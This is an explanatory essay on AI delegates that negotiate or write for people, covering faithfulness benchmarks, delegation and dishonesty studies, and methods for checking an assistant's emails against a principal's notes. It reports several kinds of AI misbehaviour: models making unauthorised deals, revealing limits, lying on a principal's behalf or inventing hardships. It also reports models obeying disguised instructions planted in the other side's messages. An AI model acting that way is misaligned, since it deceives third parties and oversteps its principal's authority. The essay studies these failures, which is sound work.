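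The models usually respected the principal's limit but often revealed it. They made deals beyond the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model, and disclosed the limit in 2% to 80%. In one dispute over an internet bill, a model asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless the company agreed to a figure "at or above $145". The company settled at $145. In Project Deal, Rowan's cowboy similarly advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, but this revealed little because every participant started with the same budget.

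Liu measures the cost of such a disclosure by how much of the available gain the agent keeps:

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's limit and v* is the best deal a faithful agent could reach. If the tenant's limit is $100 and the best possible deal is $200, a settlement of $170 scores 0.7 and one of $100 scores 0. The careful program averaged 0.70. After Liu added one sentence stating the program's limit, it averaged 0.00. This is a worst case because the benchmark's other side always exploits a limit it learns. Liu points out that language models often fail to do so, and Sam might not do so either.

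Some models also followed instructions from the other side. When a message contained a hidden or disguised instruction, such as a fake compliance check requiring a passport number, models obeyed in 5% to 57% of cases. False deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect. A delegate therefore has to treat the other side's messages as information to weigh, not as instructions from the principal.

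Liu tried several fixes on one model. Adding a checklist of duties to its instructions made no clear difference to faithful success. A program that blocked unauthorised deals stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't check messages, so the agent still revealed the limit. A third fix reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. All 17 models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ran with little or no reasoning before each reply. The strongest commercial models might do much better.

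The score also leaves out lies to the other side, which matter to Sam. Liu's definition of candour rules out false factual claims on the principal's behalf, but the results don't use the check for them. An agent could write "yep I'm here!" when the flat is empty and still count as faithful.

### Lies the principal never asked for

Muse presumably lied without any encouragement from Robb. In other cases, the principal leaves room for a lie and benefits from it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how this happens. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would get 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others gave the job to a machine:

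| Who reported, and how | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These figures were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. The last figure may somewhat overstate how dishonest people were, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

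Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of giving the instruction. To cheat with a rule, a person has to write something like "when I roll a two, report a six", which is plainly an instruction to lie. With the dial, they only have to say they care about profit, and the machine turns that goal into false reports. The person collects the money, can still think of themselves as honest, and can truthfully say they never asked for a lie.

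Written instructions can work the same way. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". But written instructions had a much weaker effect than the dial. When 390 people wrote their own, they judged that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Outside readers put the figure at 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have been hinting without admitting it, even to themselves.

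The delegate can still refuse, and human delegates often did. People whom Köbis and colleagues paid to follow the instructions complied with only 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%. Köbis and colleagues also found that warnings reduced the models' cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity did less. All of the models they tested are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The tenant could still end the note with "don't say anything that isn't true".

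Suppose the tenant writes "get me out of the late fee". The assistant falsely tells Sam that the bank froze the tenant's account by mistake, and Sam waives the fee. The model chose the sentence most likely to achieve the tenant's reasonable goal. Nobody decided to lie as a person typing that sentence would have, but Sam still lost the money because of a lie. The tenant may never find out how the assistant got the fee waived. Köbis and colleagues mention a real product with a similar problem. It was marketed as helping consumers write compelling reviews, and drew a penalty for turning vague guidance into specific false claims.

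Judging delegates by their results could make the problem worse. Suppose an honest assistant gets 40% of late fees waived and a dishonest one gets 60%. Tenants who see only the results will choose the dishonest one, even if none of them wants it to lie. The evidence that lying gets better results is weak so far, since misconduct didn't raise payouts in the PRESENT games. But those games had fixed rules and known stakes, which left little room to win sympathy with an invented hardship such as a frozen bank account.

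### What the delegate owes the addressee

The assistant works for the tenant and Sam can ask questions, so the assistant doesn't have to argue Sam's side, just as a lawyer isn't expected to argue the other side's case. It can keep asking for $200 without revealing how little compensation the tenant would accept.

Withholding information is different from stating something false. If the assistant gives no reason for the late rent, Sam knows one is missing and can ask for it, or decide how much to trust the tenant without it. But if it invents a frozen bank account, Sam thinks the question is settled and acts on the false answer. The tenant's approval can't excuse the invention, because Sam never agreed to the risk.

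Bluffing about one's position is a harder case. People who haggle often say "that's my final offer" when it isn't, and the other side often expects this. An assistant that never exaggerated might put the tenant at a disadvantage against a landlord who did. This convention partly excuses a principal who chooses to bluff, but it excuses a delegate much less for bluffing without permission, because the tenant then has to live with a threat they didn't make. The tenant also seems to lose little if the assistant gives up the tactic. Presenting soft preferences as fixed demands had almost no relation to payouts in PRESENT, and the assistant can hold out for a higher figure without claiming that the tenant will accept nothing else.

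The rule against guessing facts about the principal matters even more in a live exchange, where their location, their mood and whether they have seen a message can all change within minutes. When Usman texted from outside the building, Muse could have replied:

> I'm Matt's AI assistant. He hasn't confirmed this pickup, and I don't know whether he's home. I've messaged him, but please don't wait unless you hear from him.

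That would have embarrassed Robb a little and saved a family 20 minutes on the pavement. Usman would also have known whose mistake it was.

A statement can also become false after the delegate sends it. Suppose the assistant has told Sam that the tenant will pay on the 14th, and on the 13th it sees that the tenant's account is nearly empty. The balance is private, but Sam may be relying on the rent to pay a mortgage. The assistant should try to reach the tenant first. If it can't, it could write to Sam in its own name that it is no longer sure the payment will arrive on the 14th and that Jo will confirm the date. This reveals something the tenant might have wanted to keep quiet, but it seems justified because the assistant gave Sam the date, and the message withdraws that assurance without mentioning the balance.

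## How to check a text against the notes

Researchers have spent years developing methods to check automatic summaries against their sources. These methods can also check a delegate's text against the principal's notes, but only after some changes. Without them, even the finished email to Sam would score poorly, because an expansion has to add content, which a summary shouldn't do.

### Errors in summaries

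Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to find unfaithful words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Each article had five summaries, four by AI systems of the time and one by a BBC journalist. The annotators sorted the errors into two kinds: intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the article, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material from outside it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected to run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. AI summaries of it contained both kinds of error. Calling Khan a "former London mayor" was intrinsic, and calling Goldsmith "Nigel" was extrinsic.

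It is more useful to ask whether the notes contradict a claim or merely fail to support it. "I'll pay on the 15th" contradicts the tenant's note, so someone has to correct it. "I'm in hospital" is true and compatible with the note, but the note alone isn't enough to decide whether the sentence belongs in the email.

Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, but 77% of the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations too. The journalists knew things about the story that the article didn't mention, and what they added was presumably true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that a summary may go beyond its source if the additions are true and improve the summary.

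### Splitting, testing and counting

The standard check has three steps. The checker splits the text into single claims, tests whether the source entails each one, and calculates the share that pass:

support = claims that the source entails / all claims in the text

According to *CHI* (2026), which proposes a new measure of faithfulness, a method called FActScore established this approach in 2023 by splitting biographies into small facts and checking each one against Wikipedia. The entailment test can use a classifier, which is a model trained on pairs of texts to recognise when one follows from the other, or a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

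Entailment is a much better guide to faithfulness than shared vocabulary. In Maynez and colleagues' tests, an entailment classifier's scores correlated at 0.43 with people's judgements of faithfulness, compared with less than 0.2 for measures of word overlap. But a summary can get a perfect entailment score by copying one sentence from the source, so a checker also has to measure how much of the source the summary covers. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark deals with this by disqualifying evasive answers (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). One example in the paper is a reply that wind energy is clean but "has some challenges too", when the user had asked for its key advantages and disadvantages.

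The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. "I'll pay the rent in full on the 14th" fails as a single claim because the note doesn't include "in full". Split into three claims (that Jo will pay, on the 14th, and in full), it scores two out of three.

Partly supported claims are very common. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. When Claude Opus 5 gave a quotation for a claim, the quotation fully supported the claim only 37.8% of the time, but at least partly supported it 99.7% of the time. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 79.0% and 99.8%. A checker who accepted partial support would have passed almost all of these claims, including those that went further than the evidence. In a delegate's email, the unsupported part of a sentence could be a promise that isn't in the notes.

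### How reliable the models and the judges are

Leading models still add unsupported claims when they summarise. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, gave models more than 7,700 articles and told them to use only the information in each article and not to infer anything. Its detector flagged 3.3% of the summaries by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but over 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The FACTS Grounding benchmark requires longer answers and fails a response for a single unsupported claim. On that test, Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude Opus 4.5 38%. The large difference between Gemini 3 Pro's two results is a reason to name the test when quoting a model's "hallucination rate".

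Newer models have replaced all of these, but the problem remained in 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five kinds of documents. Four automatic checkers that could consult only the source document gave the models average scores of 0.72 to 0.80, so roughly 20% to 28% of the claims lacked support or the checkers failed to find it. Unsupported claims were also the main failure in the 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that Williams (2026) scored for *Faithful by Design*.

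None of these rates applies directly to the tenant's assistant. A 13-word note is much easier to read correctly than a long report, but it leaves far more for the model to add.

Automatic judges agree with people fairly often. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched human verdicts on factual consistency about 91% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did just as well for about a fortieth of the price. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), agreement ranged from 82% to 95%, depending on the judge and on which person it was compared with.

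The agreement rate can hide what matters most, which is how many errors the judge catches. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and people had rated about 79% of these as fully supported. The two judges they chose for FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right 72% and 76% of the time. A judge that approved every response would have been right 79% of the time and caught nothing. The numbers behind these rates can be worked out from the published results:

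| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Good responses wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| One that approves everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 |

GPT-5 was the least accurate of the three, but it would be the best choice for checking an email that nobody will review, because a false alarm usually removes a sentence from the tenant's email, while a promise it misses could cost them money. Using both judges and rechecking anything that either rejects would catch more errors but also reject more good sentences.

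Human labels also contain errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared judgments by GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the existing human labels on two older sets of summaries. The models agreed with the labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed cases of disagreement. When both models had contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other. The reviewers could read the models' explanations, which may have influenced them.

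One reason for such errors is that people tend to judge a text as a whole. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models rate each sentence in summaries that people had already judged. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts clearly followed the average of the sentence ratings more closely than the strict rule, and the evidence from the other two was weaker. When all five models flagged a sentence in a summary that people had passed, a manual check confirmed the error in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Someone reading the tenant's email could likewise approve it because most of it is fine. It is safer to label each claim separately before giving an overall verdict.

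Labelling each claim separately creates many chances for error, though. The most accurate judge in Zhang and colleagues' study misjudged 10% to 14% of sentences, so if its errors were independent, it would label every claim correctly in only 16% to 28% of emails with 12 claims. A person should therefore check at least the promises and private facts.

The model that wrote the text also shouldn't be the only one to check it. In the summarisation study by Liu and colleagues, four other models rated Claude's summaries 0.49 points below human ones for faithfulness on a five-point scale. Including Claude's own ratings cut the gap to 0.26.

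### Why a good expansion scores badly

A harmless greeting lowers a support score as much as an invented promise does. If the notes entail all six claims in an email, adding either "I hope you're well" or "I'll cover the late fee" lowers the email's score from 100% to 86%.

Summarization researchers have two ways of excusing reasonable additions, but neither solves this problem. One is to skip claims that don't need support, as FACTS Grounding does. VeriScore, one of the checkers Liu and colleagues used, skips opinions and other content it can't verify. This would excuse the greeting, but a checker might also skip "I'll cover the late fee", because nobody can verify a promise about the future by looking it up.

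The other way is to let the checker use sources beyond the original document. Liu and colleagues found this made a big difference for news reports about scientific papers. Human writers had added background that wasn't in the papers, and they scored 0.69, lower than all five models, when the checkers could use only the paper. With access to the web, the checkers found support for much of the background, and the human score recovered. For the tenant's email, the obvious outside source is the calendar. It would confirm the hospital stay, so a checker looking only for truth would approve a private fact that the tenant had left out.

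People who simplify difficult texts face a similar question, because they often need to add explanations. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) cites earlier evidence that such additions help language learners and other readers. *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (2023) concedes that they are technically hallucinations, since the original doesn't contain them, and leaves separating the helpful ones from the harmful ones to future work. In a pilot study for *PlainQAFact* (2025), existing automatic measures were poor at judging the accuracy of information added to plain-language medical summaries.

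Summaries of conversations contain another kind of addition that is often true. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) calls it "circumstantial inference", meaning a detail that the conversation suggests but nobody states, often because the speakers already know it. For example, if the tenant's daughter texted about visiting hours, a summary might add that the tenant was in hospital. This could help someone catching up on the conversation, but in an email to Sam it would reveal to an outsider something the family had no need to say to each other.

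For an expansion, the question that separates good additions from bad ones is whether the principal has allowed them. A checker can therefore use four labels:

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | If the notes are true, the claim must be true | "The boiler isn't working" |
| Authorised addition | The notes don't entail the claim, but the principal has allowed it, expressly or by clear implication | "My daughter can let someone in" |
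| Unauthorised addition | The claim is compatible with the notes, but the principal hasn't allowed it | "I'm in hospital" |
| Contradiction | The claim and the notes can't both be true | "I'll pay on the 15th" |

*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) uses a similar scheme to test whether models understand implications. It labels statements as explicit in a passage, implied by it, contradicted by it, or "neutral", meaning neither supported nor contradicted. An implied statement will usually be an authorised addition. But the greeting and the promise about the fee would both be neutral, so anyone checking an expansion has to divide that category according to what the principal has allowed.

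To apply the labels, the checker needs the notes, any standing instructions and relevant earlier messages. The defaults for different kinds of addition help with unclear cases. The agreement rates for summary judges don't show how well a model would recognise authorisation, which depends on what a particular person has permitted. Before relying on a model for this, a developer could have two people independently label a sample of emails. If they often disagree, the instructions to the model need more work.

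Even a claim that the tenant has authorised can be false, so the checker has to test for truth separately.

### Scoring a flawed draft

Suppose the assistant had produced this email from the tenant's note ("rent late, paying 14th, boiler still out, daughter has key, keep it friendly"):

> Hi Sam,
>
> I hope you're well. The rent will be late. It's been an expensive month and I'm in hospital, but I'll pay on the 15th and I'll cover the late fee.
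>
> The boiler still isn't working. My daughter has a key and can let someone in.
>
> Thanks,
> Jo

Leaving aside "Hi Sam" and "Thanks, Jo", it contains 12 claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Jo hopes Sam is well | Authorised: a courtesy that suits "keep it friendly" |
| The rent will be late | Entailed |
| It has been an expensive month | Unauthorised |
| Jo is in hospital | Unauthorised |
| Jo will pay the rent | Entailed |
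| The payment will be on the 15th | Contradiction |
| Jo will cover the late fee | Unauthorised |
| The boiler isn't working | Entailed |
| It was already out before now ("still") | Entailed |
| Jo has a daughter | Entailed |
| The daughter has a key | Entailed |
| She can let someone in | Authorised: the clear implication of mentioning the key |

Six of the 12 claims are entailed, two are authorised additions, three are unauthorised and one is a contradiction. Strict support, which counts only the entailed claims, is 6/12, or 50%. Authorised support also counts the two authorised additions, so it is 8/12, or 67%.

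The email conveys three of the note's four content points, so coverage is 75%. It misses "paying 14th" because it gives the wrong date. "Keep it friendly" is an instruction about tone and needs a separate check.

Automatic judges may underestimate how much of the notes a text covers. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a GPT-5.6-sol judge failed to credit 14.2% of the factual points that people accepted, usually because the response had paraphrased them. It never credited a point that people rejected. If a judge reports that an email leaves out the broken boiler, a person should first check the email for a paraphrase such as "we still have no working boiler".

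The percentages also underweight the promise about the fee. The next table compares the draft with two partly corrected versions and with the finished email from earlier, which had "this month's rent", the right date and a request for a repair. The last column counts commitments that go beyond the note or conflict with it.

| Version | Strict support | Authorised support | Coverage | Unauthorised commitments |
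|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed draft | 50% | 67% | 75% | 2 |
| Flawed draft without the fee promise | 55% | 73% | 75% | 1 |
| Flawed draft with everything fixed except the fee promise | 70% | 90% | 100% | 1 |
| Finished email | 64% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Strict support ranks an email that promises to pay a fee the tenant would have disputed above the finished email, because the finished email contains more additions, though all of them are authorised. Authorised support ranks the two emails correctly, but the first still scores 90%, which looks good despite that promise.

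The checker should list every commitment in full, next to the words in the notes that support it, because a count doesn't show how serious each one is. The second and third versions each have one unauthorised commitment, but paying on the 14th after promising the 15th does no harm, while the late fee costs money. If any commitment has no support in the notes, the email shouldn't go out, whatever its other scores.

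Combining all these numbers into one score would make it easier to overlook a single serious error in a delegate's email, especially if people's overall impressions set the weights. *CHI* makes a related objection to existing measures, which can give the same score to a summary with three wrong names and to another with three wrong numbers. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) merged several measures into one score, which matched human judgements better than the separate measures did. That is useful for ranking answers to questions.

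Repetition can also inflate the percentages, so the checker should count each claim only once. If the flawed draft repeated its six entailed claims in different words, counting them again would bring the total to 18 claims and raise strict support from 50% to 67%.

### What claim counts miss

A draft can get every claim right and still misrepresent the tenant through certainty, emphasis, order or tone.

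Of these, certainty is the most like an ordinary claim. A checker that looks only for the date would pass "I'll pay on the 14th", "I should be able to pay on the 14th" and "you can count on the money on the 14th", though they express different degrees of certainty. Judges can look for overstatement, but people may disagree about what counts. In the study of multimodal search, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. For a promise, the stricter reading is safer. The checker can underline words such as "definitely", "should" and "hopefully", and ask what in the notes justifies each one.

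Emphasis depends on how much space each point gets and how prominent it is. An email with one sentence about the rent and five about the boiler would seem like a complaint, even if all five only restated that the boiler was out. Counting the words on each subject would reveal the imbalance. A large imbalance should have a reason, but there is no correct proportion to aim for, because five phrases from a tired person are weak evidence of which subject matters most to them.

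The order of sentences can suggest a connection that none of them states. "The boiler still isn't working. I'll pay the rent on the 14th" could sound as though the tenant is holding back the rent until someone fixes the boiler. Putting the rent first makes that reading less likely. Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of their source more closely than human writers do. This is often harmless in a summary, but people may type notes in whatever order the points occur to them, so an email shouldn't follow that order by default.

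Tone needs a separate question, such as "How does Jo seem to feel about Sam?" A general question about quality is not enough, because polished writing can distract readers from other faults. Raters in a study by Liu and colleagues found summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human-written ones, but less faithful and less informative.

### Reconstructing the notes

A reverse check can catch some of what the counts miss. Someone who hasn't seen the notes reads the email and writes down, in a few phrases, what they think the principal asked the assistant to say. They also describe the email's tone and identify its main point. The checker then compares this reconstruction with the notes.

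For the flawed draft, a reader might write:

> rent late, expensive month, in hospital, paying 15th, will pay late fee, boiler still out, daughter has key

Three items have no counterpart in the tenant's note, and one has the wrong date. If the reader adds that Jo sounds apologetic, or that the email is mainly about money, the checker learns something that labelling each claim separately would have missed. The reader is in much the same position as Sam because they don't know what the tenant meant. Someone who has read the notes may not notice that a sentence is ambiguous.

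The reconstruction will include good additions as well as bad ones, so the checker still has to label the differences. For example, a reader of the finished email would probably write "ask for repair", which isn't in the note but is an authorised addition.

A more serious weakness is that shortening an email can remove its errors. Suppose the assistant writes "The rent will be late because the boiler is still out." The reader may shorten this to "rent late, boiler still out", which matches the note but hides the invented reason. "Let yourself in with my daughter's key" might become "daughter has key", which hides the permission. A matching reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the email is faithful, though a mismatch still shows the checker where to look. Asking the reader to list every promise, reason and permission separately would catch both errors.

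A related check on summaries did badly for a similar reason. Maynez and colleagues used one program to write questions that a summary could answer, and another to answer them from the original article. If the answers matched, the summary was counted as faithful. The results correlated at only 0.04 with people's judgements. In one summary, a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question generated from it was what type of mine had collapsed. The article also gave the answer "coal", so the check missed the nonsense in the rest of the sentence. Current models would write better questions, but the check will still miss any error the questions don't cover.

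The choice of reader matters too. A language model may fill in what people usually write in such notes, and if it also wrote the email, it may undo its own assumptions without revealing them. It can also misread how strongly a text states an opinion. GPT-5.4, for example, read arguments it had written to express mild disagreement as strong disagreement. A different model is a better reader, and a person who has dealt with landlords is better still, but only the tenant can say whether they would have been content to send the email.

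## How to test whether a system represents its principal

An email can pass every check against its note even if the assistant ignored the note. Most tenants with a broken boiler want it repaired, for example, so a standard letter would often be right. Claim-level scores can't detect this because they judge one text at a time. To find out whether a system depends on its principal, a tester has to change what the principal supplies and see whether the output changes accordingly. Researchers did this with human helpers in the early 1990s.

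### Two pictures and one keyboard

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person who is pointing to letters. People who had hardly spoken seemed to produce whole sentences this way, and supporters concluded that they had been literate all along. (Someone who types on an AAC device without a helper guiding them is in a different position, because nobody else can be choosing the letters.)

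Staff at an autism programme in Schenectady, New York, began using facilitated communication in 1991. In *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested the 12 people there who seemed best at it, along with nine facilitators. The researchers expected to find at least some evidence in its favour, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method. The facilitators also believed in it, and told participants that the main purpose of the testing was "to show others that facilitated communication is real".

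Participants typed the names of everyday objects in pictures. In some trials only the participant saw a picture, and typed with or without physical support. In others the facilitator also saw a picture, either the same one or a different one. When the pictures differed, any correct label the pair typed was for the facilitator's picture. For example, if the participant saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, the pair might type "cup" but never "key". The facilitators appear not to have known that they were choosing the words.

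In a second trial that year, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) gave 21 people 20 hours of training. Some facilitators reported new abilities during the sessions, but no one showed unexpected literacy once the facilitators couldn't see or hear the questions. A systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), called the evidence that facilitators write the messages "unequivocal". Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found no later experiment on authorship. They list false allegations of sexual abuse among the method's known harms.

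In newer versions, such as the rapid prompting method, the helper usually holds a letter board instead of the person's arm. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for adequate tests of who writes these messages and found none. That doesn't prove that the helper writes all of them. Advocates' main objection, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, is that blind tests make people anxious and therefore more likely to fail. Anxiety could explain silence or wrong answers, but it can't easily explain why answers in the 1993 trial were right for the picture that only the facilitator had seen.

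Some defenders would rather examine the style of the messages. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in facilitated writing, but concedes that this doesn't settle where the content came from. An assistant trained on Jo's old emails could write "I'll cover the late fee" exactly as Jo would, even if Jo never meant to offer that.

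The researchers in Schenectady also had to avoid relying on the method they were testing. Participants had typed their consent with a facilitator's help, so the researchers separately obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee. Likewise, a developer who wants to know whether Jo is happy with the assistant's emails has to ask Jo through a channel the assistant doesn't control, rather than ask the assistant.

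### Changing the note, or removing it

Nobody doubts that Jo typed the five phrases, so an AI assistant differs from those facilitators. But each sentence that it adds could come from the note, from Jo's records or from the model's habits, and reading the email won't always reveal which. The two-picture trial suggests a way to find out, which we can call the changed-note test:

1. Take a note and change one fact, such as "paying 14th" to "paying 21st".
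2. Run the assistant on both versions, with the same records and instructions.
3. Show both notes and both emails to someone who doesn't know which belong together, and ask them to match them.

A reader who guesses will be right about half the time, and will match 15 or more of 20 pairs correctly only about 2% of the time. A score that high is therefore good evidence that the change affected the emails.

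Readers can match dates easily, so the test reveals more when the notes differ in something that models tend to flatten. For example, "keep it friendly" could become "keep it firm", or strong support for a fuel tax could become mild support. If readers match every date but do no better than chance on tone, the assistant is passing on Jo's facts in its own tone.

The tester should also look for changes that the new fact doesn't justify. Suppose the email that promises payment on the 21st includes an apology and the other email doesn't. The longer delay may have prompted the apology, or the difference may be random, since a model's output varies from one run to the next. Running each note ten times helps the tester tell which. A difference as large as nine apologies in ten emails for one date and two in ten for the other would rarely happen by chance.

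The same test can detect leaks. The tester keeps the note as it is, but replaces the hospital stay in Jo's calendar with a holiday. Now the right result is that readers can't tell which calendar the assistant saw. This takes more pairs to establish. A reader who gets 10 out of 20 right may seem to be guessing, but that score is also compatible with someone who would be right about 70% of the time in the long run. With 100 right out of 200, the figure falls to about 56%. (DelegationBench's matched pairs use the same idea to study when a model decides to act.)

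The changed-note test misses anything that both emails share. If both include a promise to cover the late fee, readers will still match the dates perfectly. The empty-note test is meant to catch these additions. The tester removes the note, keeps the instruction to write to the landlord, and sees what the assistant does. A careful assistant would ask what Jo wants to say. If the tester makes it write anyway, everything specific in the email comes from the records or the model.

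Suppose a model apologizes in 35 of 50 emails written without a note and in 36 of 50 written from Jo's note. The note made almost no difference, so the model apologizes by default, not in response to Jo.

The two conditions must be identical in every other way. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulating participants in experiments, includes a version that gives the model no role, demographic details or life story, only the two lines of instructions that every version shares. Differences in results between versions therefore can't come from the wording of the task.

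A score that seems impressive on its own can be ordinary compared with this baseline. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, models that use information about a person to predict their answers to new questions.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed individual information | 0.748 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
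| Random answers | 0.629 |

The full twin beat random answers by 0.119, and a model that knew nothing about the person beat them by 0.105, so about 88% of the improvement had nothing to do with the individual. If a company reported only "75% accurate", the figure would be true, but readers could learn very little from it about how well the system represents the person.

A sentence that the model writes even when the note is empty may still be right for Jo, who presumably does want the boiler repaired. The empty-note test shows only that the sentence's presence in the output is no evidence of what Jo wants, so the sentence has to be justified by the note alone.

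### Differences between people

If assistants represent their principals, they should write different things for different people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) examined this on a public website where AI agents discuss issues for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. It can then join new discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name and rank proposed group statements, often without the user knowing that the discussion exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, and it interviews them about that topic first.

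The researchers converted the opinions into embeddings and measured how similar those in the same discussion were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, from its memory of the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

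In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of the agents had a substantial memory of their users. Opinions from agents with longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's, though their data can't establish this. If they are right, an agent would represent Jo better by asking one question about this month's rent than by relying on years of old emails.

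The interview result is based on only 33 opinions. The people who asked for an interview may already have held more distinctive views, and they may also have picked more divisive topics.

Even in a large sample, differences between the emails don't show that they are accurate. An assistant that gave each tenant a random grievance would produce varied emails and misrepresent almost everyone. Similar emails can also be accurate, because 50 tenants with broken boilers mostly have the same thing to say. A better test is to shuffle the emails and ask readers to match each one to a short description of its principal. An assistant that assigned random grievances would fail this test because its emails wouldn't fit the descriptions.

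### What the person went on to say

A more direct test is to hide something the person really said and see whether the delegate says it. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 137 recorded meetings in which four people played members of a team designing a remote control. The researchers drew a profile of one participant from the first 60% of each meeting, then located the claims and proposals that this person made in the last 40%. Shortly before each one, the delegate had to decide whether to speak and what to say, using only the conversation up to that point. It got credit if it made the same point within five turns without repeating what others had said or making something up.

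In one meeting, somebody asked whether there were lights beneath the buttons. A delegate that had only the transcript stayed silent. The researchers' own system, CAPA, suggested putting the lights around the buttons or inside them, and the real participant had gone on to say almost exactly that. CAPA keeps a running record of open questions, decisions, and who has said what. These are the results for 1,126 such moments:

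| Outcome | Transcript only | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the person's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |

CAPA made the right point twice as often, but it also spoke twice as often without earning credit. Some of these uncredited attempts were late or incomplete, and others made a different point from the person's. Khan and colleagues report that only 0.6% of CAPA's output was hallucinated, but they count only content with no support in the profile, the meeting or the system's record of the meeting. A point supported by the profile would not count as a hallucination, even if the person would have chosen to make a different one.

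The test also favours delegates that speak often, because the person had something to say at each of these moments. It doesn't show how often CAPA would speak when the person would have kept quiet, which matters if silence was a deliberate choice. Both delegates used GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced, and the participants were acting out a scenario. In ten real research meetings, CAPA made the person's point 73.6% of the time, but that figure comes from only 47 moments.

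In a similar test of the tenant's assistant, researchers could ask volunteers to type a short note and then write the whole email themselves. The assistant would write its own version from the note alone. Comparing the two emails would show which reasons, apologies and requests people add to their notes, and whether the assistant adds the same ones.

Even a perfect delegate wouldn't score 100%, because people are inconsistent. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to over 500 questions from more than 2,000 people. In its tests, digital twins predicted 71.72% of the answers correctly. That was 87.67% of the accuracy achieved by using the same people's answers from another occasion, so the realistic ceiling was about 82%. To measure the ceiling for emails, a tester could ask some of the volunteers to expand their note again a month later.

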